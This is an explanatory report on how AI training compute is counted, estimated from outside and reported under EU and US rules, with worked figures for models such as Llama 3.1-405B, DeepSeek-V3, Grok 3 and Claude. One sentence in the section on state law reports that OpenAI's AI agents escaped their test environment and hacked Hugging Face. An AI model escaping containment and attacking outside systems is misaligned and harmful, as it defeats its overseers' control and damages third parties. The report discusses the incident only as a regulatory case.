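The European Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That is reasonable for text collected from the web, but the exception isn't limited to other people's data. On a literal reading, the developer of the invented model could publish its synthetic data and lower its figure from 8 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 without changing the model.

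Distillation raises a similar problem on a larger scale. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", often by matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training used 3% as much compute as the teacher's, according to the Epoch AI article. A table that listed only the student's training compute would make the student look remarkably efficient.

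Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would cause a different error, because the same operations could be counted more than once. The teacher may have several students, and it may be a product with its own row in the table. If the invented model's teacher had a row, the teacher's entry would be 8 × 10^25 operations and the student's 17.5 × 10^25. The entries would sum to 25.5 × 10^25, but the developer performed only 17.5 × 10^25. The European Commission leaves the teacher's training out, which is the better choice for a headline figure as long as the student's entry names the teacher.

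Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher, even where they exclude the compute used to train it. The Commission's exclusion mentions only training, so its general rule probably counts the compute used to run the teacher too. Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, processing a token with it takes about 20 operations per student parameter, compared with six for training the student on that token.

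### Base models and the one-third rule

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the training compute of any model built on it. If a hobbyist fine-tuned Llama 3.1-405B for an afternoon, the resulting model would therefore have a figure of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost all of it used by Meta. That figure fairly describes what went into the model, but it would be misleading in a ranking of developers. A table can avoid this problem by listing inherited and added compute separately.

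Training compute is harder to count when a developer combines several models. The European Commission counts the training compute of every model whose parameters a developer merges. Erben and colleagues would count a shared base model once and add the training specific to each version. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, they would count only the largest component's compute. Ten components of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, while adding them would give 10^26. They chose the lower figure for practicality and accept that a developer could use it to hide compute.

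The Frontier Model Forum treats combined parts as one model, and counts all their compute, if the developer trained them together at least for a while. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter are two models, even if every customer uses both.

Counting training compute also requires deciding whether a modified model belongs to its original developer or to the company that modified it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes the legal provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is relative because larger models take more compute to train on the same amount of data.

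If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, the substitute limit is about a quarter of the ordinary one, so a company with less information would face a stricter test.

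A threshold of a third of the original compute is a poor test of whether a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning on a modest dataset, using far less compute than that, quickly had a material effect on capabilities. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after additional training that took about 2% of its original compute. The rule makes more sense as a way to decide whose name belongs on an entry, because a modification that used a third as much compute as the original was a substantial project, whatever its effect on the model.

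### Failed runs and repeated operations

The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both leave discarded versions of a model out of training compute. The Forum does so because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. The Commission excludes computation that helped only through lessons people learned, such as exploratory research that led to a more efficient training method.

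This is convincing if the figure describes the model, but not if it describes all the computation the developer used. A company that used a lot of computation to find an efficient method and then needed only a short final run would get a lower figure than one that ran an inefficient method once. The Commission's rule also has an odd boundary, because a developer that discards 90 of 100 synthetic samples must count the computation used to generate all 100, but one that discards everything after a failed data experiment needn't count any.

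It is easier to decide whether to count repeated operations. During training, a chip normally stores the intermediate results of each prediction because it needs them to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Developers can save memory by discarding these results and calculating them again later. Repeating the entire prediction step adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of a third. The repeated operations do not make the model more capable, so the Commission and the Forum both exclude them. A figure based on the chips' recorded activity may still include them, and anyone comparing that figure with one from the six-times rule would have to subtract them first.

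Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because many chips perform them with a single instruction. Epoch AI converts each such pair to two FLOP, which matches how manufacturers state chip speeds. Someone compiling a league table who copied the lower count without converting it would halve the model's figure.

### Operations at different precision

Developers can train with numbers that occupy 16 bits, 8 bits or, on some chips, 4 bits. Each halving typically doubles the number of operations the same hardware can do per second, according to Erben and colleagues. An NVIDIA H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and roughly twice that at 8 bits. If two developers trained on identical clusters for 100 days, one with 16-bit numbers and the other with 8-bit numbers, the second could report twice as much compute.

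The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count operations equally, whatever their precision. The Forum argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues add that, at the same FLOP total, a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained at 16. That supports counting 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, but it doesn't establish whether the same should apply at 4 bits, where a number can take only 16 values and rounding is far coarser.

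An alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one. If the invented model's developer did all its pretraining at 8 bits, its weighted pretraining figure would be 2.5 × 10^25. A rival with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit pretraining would then rank above it, despite having a lower plain count. The weighted figure would track machine time more closely, but the plain count is probably a better guide to what the model learned.

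Any set of weights would be partly arbitrary, because developers often mix precisions within one run and the speed gained from lower precision depends on the machine. Of the supercomputers described earlier, El Capitan gained far more than LineShine did.

More radical designs make it harder to treat all operations as equal. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a type of model that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They recommend counting the operations actually performed, but their example lowers the usual coefficient of six to 0.16 on the grounds that BitNet's operations use about 38 times less energy. This weights operations by energy, which contradicts their own rule that all operations count equally. A table could avoid the problem by giving the unweighted total alongside the share of the run that used each precision.

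### The rules compared

The table sets out the three written conventions and applies them to the invented model, assuming that its synthetic data is private.

| Computation | European Commission, cumulative figure | Frontier Model Forum | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Included | No separate rule | Accounts differ |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | No rule | Excluded |
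| Training a teacher model | Excluded | No rule | No explicit rule |
| Existing models used as components | Included | Included if the developer trains the parts together | Included |
| Failed runs | Excluded | Excluded | No explicit rule |
| Operations repeated to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | No explicit rule |
| Lower-precision operations | Equal weight | Equal weight | Equal weight |
| Tolerance | 30% of the reported estimate | Omissions that change the total by less than 5% | Confidence label on each estimate |
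| Invented model | 8 × 10^25 | Probably 7 × 10^25 | 5 or 7 × 10^25 |

The inconsistency over fine-tuning mentioned earlier leaves two possible totals for Epoch AI. A note to the Epoch AI article supports the higher one, because it describes the institute's figures as the sum of pretraining and post-training, excluding synthetic data.

American state laws are much shorter on this subject. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. By that count, the invented model used 7 × 10^25 operations. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or failed runs.

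New York's legislature treated distillation differently in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered a student model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, so the teacher's operations did not have to be added to the student's. Lawmakers later agreed to bring the act closer to California's law.

The European Commission's 30% tolerance is wide enough to matter near a threshold. A developer could report 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented model and be within the permitted error if the true figure were anywhere from 5.6 × 10^25 to 10.4 × 10^25. The Commission also asks for two significant figures, which makes the report look more exact than it needs to be. Neither the tolerance nor the choice of blocks affects whether this model exceeds the EU's present threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because pretraining alone is five times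 that amount, but both could change the model's rank in a league table.

### Matching the rule to the use

A forecaster needs a rule that works for both old and new models. The best choice is to count pretraining plus post-training, with a separate series for each stage where the data allow it. Counting pretraining alone would give a longer consistent record, but it would show a slowdown whenever developers moved computation into reinforcement learning. Adding the computation used to generate synthetic data could show a rise only because developers had started to report it.

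Regulators have more reason to use a broad count, since they want to catch capable models however they became capable. The Commission's cumulative figure suits that purpose fairly well, but a developer must estimate it before the main pretraining run begins, when it may not know how much reinforcement learning will follow. A regulator that only wanted an early warning could use planned pretraining compute and rely on tests of the finished model for everything else.

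Cost accounting needs the widest boundary. It should include failed runs and repeated operations, because both take up chips that the developer could have used for something else. The total for the invented model would be 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP plus a share of its teacher's compute. If four students used the teacher equally, each share would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the model's total to 11.5 × 10^25. Chip-hours or money would still measure cost better than FLOP, because an 8-bit operation costs less than a 16-bit one.

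The most defensible headline figure for a public ranking of models is pretraining plus post-training compute, including the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. For the invented model, that total is 7 × 10^25. The compute used to generate synthetic data belongs in its own column, because companies that buy or download data usually can't know how much was used. If a developer published all five blocks, a forecaster, a regulator and an accountant could each calculate the total they need from the same entry.

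## Estimating training compute from outside

Few developers publish even the pretraining part of that total, so anyone compiling a table has to estimate most of its entries. They can multiply the size of the model by the amount of text it processed, or the speed of the chips by the time they ran. When a developer keeps all these inputs secret, outsiders have to work from test scores, prices or spending, and the errors are much larger.

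### Counting the operations

The six-times rule allows two operations per parameter for predicting each token and four for working out the adjustments. The adjustments take more because the training software works backwards through the model and makes two calculations at each parameter. The first is how much a small change in the parameter would have altered the error. The second is how much a small change in the incoming number would have altered it, which the software needs to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, making four operations in total. Applying the adjustments adds almost nothing, because it happens once per batch and a batch can contain millions of tokens.

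The rule uses the number of tokens processed, which is larger than the dataset if the model trains on some of the text more than once. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the dataset size by the number of passes through the data. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 processed about 13 trillion tokens, with two passes through its text. If so, counting only the distinct tokens would cut the compute estimate roughly in half.

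Llama 3.1-405B is the best large example because Meta published so much about it. The model is dense and processed 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own paper gives the same total, as *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's estimates up to early 2025, records.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would put DeepSeek-V3 above Llama 3.1-405B instead of far below it.

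The rule also has smaller errors. Language models contain a lookup table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Including its entries in the parameter count makes the estimate slightly too high, because looking them up takes no arithmetic. The rule also leaves out the extra arithmetic needed to compare each token with the others, which grows with the length of the text, and this makes the estimate too low. Epoch AI publishes a formula for each type of layer, so anyone who knows the model's design can add up the layers and avoid both errors.

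For most models near the top of a table, the inputs are a much bigger problem than the formula. *Compute-intensive models* gives ByteDance's Doubao-pro 2.505 × 10^25 FLOP, based on 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens. The parameter count comes from a post on a Chinese investors' website, which also mentioned an 800-billion-parameter model. Using that figure instead would give 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The token count comes from a report of 500 terabytes of data, an assumption that ByteDance used a tenth of it, and a conversion rate of 167 million tokens per gigabyte. The entry is labeled "Speculative", but its four significant figures suggest a more certain estimate.

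### Timing the hardware

The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the machines that trained it:

compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves on useful operations. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%, and NVIDIA reported 41–42% for its Nemotron-4 340B model.

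Epoch AI demonstrates the hardware method on ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image model. OpenAI said that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers and that utilisation was 30%. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI generally prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually involves guessing the utilisation.

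If a developer has published enough for both methods, readers can check one estimate against the other. R&D World gives about 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1-405B and 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3. Meta used H100s, while DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower links between chips.

| | Llama 3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
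| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| FLOP by counting operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 31 million | 2.8 million |
| FLOP if the chips had run at 16-bit peak speed | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Implied utilisation | 34% | 33% |
| FLOP from hardware, at 30–50% utilisation | 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0–5.0 × 10^24 |

The implied utilisation is ordinary for both models, so the published figures are consistent. The check also reveals the mistake of counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, because doing 6.0 × 10^25 operations in 2.8 million chip-hours would have required the chips to run at about six times their 16-bit peak speed.

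DeepSeek-V3 also shows how precision can distort a hardware estimate. DeepSeek did much of the training at 8 bits, and an H100's peak speed at that precision is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An outsider who knew this and assumed the usual 30–50% utilisation would have estimated 6–10 × 10^24 FLOP, which is two to three times too high, because the run achieved only about 16% of the 8-bit peak.

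### How an error range builds up

Suppose an outsider knows only that a developer has trained a model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The cluster's peak speed at 16-bit precision is 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The table starts with a run of known length and adds one unknown at a time.

| Unknown | Range of possible totals, FLOP | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, 30–50%, in a 90-day run | 2.3–3.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
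| Length of the run as well, 60–120 days | 1.5–5.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 |
| Share of the cluster used as well, half to all | 0.8–5.1 × 10^26 | 6.7 |
| Precision as well, 16 or 8 bits | 0.8–10.3 × 10^26 | 13 |

The ends of these ranges are unlikely, because every unknown would have to be at its extreme in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Leaving precision aside, the middle of the range is about 2.0 × 10^26. Utilisation can move that figure by a factor of about 1.3 either way, and the length of the run and the share of the cluster by about 1.4 each. Adding the squares of these factors' logarithms, taking the square root and converting back gives a combined factor of about 1.7. This narrows the spread from nearly sevenfold to threefold, with a range of 1.1–3.5 × 10^26.

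Errors in guessing numerical precision don't average out as well, because one wrong guess can double the whole estimate. This affects small models too. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers didn't report the precision or whether they had used the chip's fastest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details alone could change the compute figure by a factor of four.

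The institute's confidence labels depend on how much it has to assume. An estimate is "Confident" (an error factor of three) if the developer reported everything or the institute had to guess only utilisation, and "Likely" (a factor of ten) if there is more ambiguity. It is "Speculative" (a factor of about thirty) if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for things like training time and hardware. Each model gets one label for its compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three, so a well-supported compute figure can have a low-confidence label.

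GPT-4 is a typical speculative entry. Transformer reported that leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so at 30–50% utilisation the run took 1.8–3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. Epoch's wider range is sensible because the chip count and run length are second-hand.

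### Grok 3

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch based its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much as Grok 2. With GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP as the minimum for Grok 2, those statements imply more than 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3.

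That minimum is not very firm. GPT-4's compute could be less than half the figure used, and Tom's Hardware reported that Elon Musk, xAI's head, said Grok 3's pretraining took ten times the compute of Grok 2. A multiple of ten would lower the minimum to 2.1 × 10^26. The multiples of ten and 15 may not describe training compute. In R&D World's account, both compare xAI's new supercomputer with its old one, and a machine ten times as powerful doesn't necessarily do ten times as much work in one run. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2, 3.0 × 10^25, can't serve as a check because it relies partly on the comparison with Grok 3.

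Chip-hours suggest a somewhat lower total. R&D World reported around 200 million chip-hours for Grok 3, which would be 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the H100's 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies a utilisation of 65%, well above the institute's usual range of 30–50%. Utilisation within that range would put the total at 2.1–3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. However, if xAI trained mostly at 8 bits, Epoch AI's estimate implies a utilisation of 33%, which is within the usual range.

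Grok 4 presents the same puzzle. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, so a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would mean 57% utilisation at 16-bit precision or 28% at 8-bit. Epoch AI says both the FLOP and chip-hour figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

*Compute-intensive models* nonetheless labels Grok 3 "Confident". That seems generous for an estimate that depends on loosely worded multiples, although a factor of three in either direction, from 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, covers all the alternatives above except the lowest. Grok 3 almost certainly took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 is too uncertain for its second digit to mean much.

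### Estimates from test scores and spending

When a developer reveals neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute on each curve that corresponds to the score of the model in question, and combines the results from many benchmarks. To test the method, it leaves out some of the scores and checks that the estimate stays reasonable.

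Estimating training compute from benchmark scores gives the compute that a typical developer would have needed to reach those scores. If a developer reached them with a third of that compute, the method overstates its total threefold. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curves that relate scores to compute on models of similar efficiency. For leading models of 2024, it fitted them only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This can't correct for an efficiency advantage that the developer has kept secret. Using more benchmarks doesn't help either, because a more efficient developer is likely to do better on most of them.

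Some compute figures in league tables are estimates converted from a model's benchmark scores. They are common among the leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.7 × 10^25) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10^25). Epoch AI warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to performance, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

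Money offers another route:

compute ≈ cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that renting an H100 cost $1.90–2.20 an hour. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Epoch AI also estimated Grok 4's cost at $490 million, but this doesn't independently check its compute figure, because both rely on the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours.

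Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better test because the cost came from the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that training it had cost "a few $10M's". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* contrasts this with earlier reports of billions. If "a few" means two to five, the formula gives between 1.0 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP over the usual ranges of price and utilisation. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate of 3.7 × 10^25 is near the top of that range. The agreement is only rough, because Anthropic may well have paid more per hour than these 2025 prices or used other chips. The earlier reports were much further off, overstating the cost by a factor of at least twenty.

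A company's total spending is a much weaker guide to the training compute of a single model. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $140 million, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would account for about 1.4% of that. Serving customers and running experiments can easily take up the rest, so total spending gives an upper bound that is too high to be useful.

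Extrapolating from a developer's earlier models can fail just as badly. Each of OpenAI's main GPT models had been about a hundred times the size of the one before, so the trend pointed to 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's pretraining took less compute than GPT-4.5's, which it estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A table entry based on the trend would have been too high by a factor of more than 15. Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he thought would have been irresponsible.

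### What Anthropic has disclosed

Outside estimates can rarely be checked against a developer's own figures, but Anthropic has made some limited checks possible. In March 2025 it contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, after he published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic told him that the model would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. Mollick then added a note reporting this, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

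Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, that would cost about $47 million, so the estimate is consistent with both parts of Anthropic's statement. This is a weak test, however, because the estimate's "Likely" label allowed for anything up to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the statement ruled out only the top of that range.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a broader disclosure on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same points on social media that day. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported McCandlish's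 view that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he acknowledged that he couldn't see their data. If he is right, this hidden efficiency would explain why estimates based on benchmark scores were too high.

The disclosure doesn't give a total for any model or name the ones below 10^26, and Anthropic didn't publish its counting rule. "Most" could include small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether the figure includes compute for synthetic data and teacher models. If Anthropic used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private data for it, the model would be below 10^26 by California's definition and above it by the European Commission's.

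Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed guesses about several developers' training runs, argued in a reply to backslashN that the largest models may still exceed 10^26. He thinks the statement probably describes Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. He points out that it is consistent with higher totals for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5.

Kaplan's article contains a hint in Nesov's favour. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, Kaplan suggested that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP. It would be odd to describe this as a future possibility if all of Anthropic's strongest models were already below that level.

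Nesov also revised his own figures, and the revision shows how much an estimate can depend on assumptions that nobody outside the company can check. He had worked out the size of the Opus 4 models from Anthropic's prices, by asking how large a model the company could serve at a reasonable profit. He then assumed a ratio of training tokens to active parameters. Putting that ratio into the six-times rule gives

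compute ≈ 6 × tokens per parameter × parameters^2

He first guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To reconcile the smaller model with Anthropic's prices, he assumed that the company's chips ran less efficiently when serving customers. The formula squares the number of parameters, so reducing that number by less than a third roughly halved the estimate, and halving the tokens per parameter halved it again.

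Nesov's estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now assumed that Anthropic had trained at 16 bits instead of 8. Both versions are plausible and fit the prices, but their compute totals differ fourfold. Nesov chose the new version to agree with Anthropic's disclosure, so it can't confirm that disclosure.

Epoch AI's estimates are harder to assess. Its published figures range from 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus to 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, and all are for models from 2024 and 2025. Kaplan's statement covers 2026, so it doesn't directly contradict any of them. Epoch AI does not appear to have responded to the disclosure or revised its figures by the following day.

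The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is the most doubtful. Epoch AI puts its training compute between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic could advance the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, the lower half of that range looks more likely than before, unless the company became much more efficient after training Opus 4. Such a gain is quite possible, since Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

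## Getting figures from developers and checking them

Developers hold the records that would confirm or correct most of these estimates. European law requires them to report the compute figure for their largest models to the European Commission, in confidence. American state laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, but don't require those developers to report it.

### What the laws require

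The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two ways to get training compute figures from developers. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the 10^25 FLOP condition, or of learning that it will, and must include the information that shows this. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Open models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from the documentation requirement. A developer that supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

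The public sees none of this, because officials must protect trade secrets. Even companies that build products on a model are entitled only to a shorter set of documents, which includes the model's parameter count but not its training compute.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, must publish a transparency report for it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to give a compute figure. Developers calculate training compute themselves, and a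 published report suggests at most that the developer's figure was above 10^26.

That unpublished sum can decide whether the law applies to an incident. In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident fell outside SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP alone. Nobody outside OpenAI and the state can check the arithmetic behind the state's conclusion.

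New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups them with California's law as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who has to establish which models the law covers would presumably need to see compute records, so Illinois may become the first state where an outsider checks them.

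President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the federal government of any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and how it did in safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, had to report that too. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in a month. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

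Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold than California's. It proposed in June that federal obligations should cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes its training is more efficient.

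However, the proposal would add little to a league table. Developers would publish safety frameworks, model descriptions and six-monthly risk reports, with trade secrets redacted. Independent evaluators would see the unredacted versions but could not disclose "model architecture, cost, or size". The public would learn only that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Who comes under it | What happens to the compute figure |
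|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Goes to the Commission in confidence |
| EU technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, apart from some open ones | Goes to the AI Office on request |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No duty to state it |
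| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Not among the main duties |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Not among the main duties, though auditors may need it from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Went to the federal government, not the public |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also pass a revenue or spending test | No duty to publish it |

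The threshold determines how many models a regulator hears about. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103–306) and 81 above 10^26 (45–148). They extrapolated from Epoch AI's data, so if outsiders have been overestimating some developers' compute, the forecast for 10^26 is probably too high.

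Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer couldn't tell whether the rule applied to it without knowing how much compute another developer's largest run used, so an authority would have to collect reliable figures first.

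### Proposals for fuller reporting

Heim and Koessler argue that compute suits early reporting better than most other facts about a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned model and dataset or from the chips it has reserved, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. They add that a company renting out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods.

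A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or roughly 3,300 chips for 90 days. A provider would usually notice a rental that large. But it can't easily tell whether the chips are training a model or serving its users, and a developer can divide its work among several providers or use its own data centres. A provider's report would therefore give only an upper limit on the training compute a developer could have used on that provider's chips.

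California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required operators of computing clusters to adopt written procedures for any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the bill placed duties on developers, compute providers and auditors, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act place them only on developers.

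Falling compute requirements make reporting by cloud providers harder to design. backslashN pointed out that some plans for international agreements assume governments could monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If developers can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic says it has, many more clusters are large enough. A reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover them, but it would also cover many customers who were only serving finished models.

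A standard form would make developers' figures easier to compare. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes one, with fields for compute, training time and energy. American proposals are vaguer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI policy proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure models, define thresholds or choose assessors.

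Developers could also file an exact figure in confidence and let the authority publish only a range. A later version of California's SB 1047 included the confidential part of this arrangement. It would have required a yearly audit and let the Attorney General demand the unredacted report, which would have been exempt from public records requests. The developer would have had to keep that report for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

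The EU already uses public ranges for the size of a model's training data. Developers use the Commission's template for summarising training data to report whether the text came to less than 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 both fall in the top range even though their training compute differs elevenfold. Ranges for compute would have to be far narrower to support a ranking.

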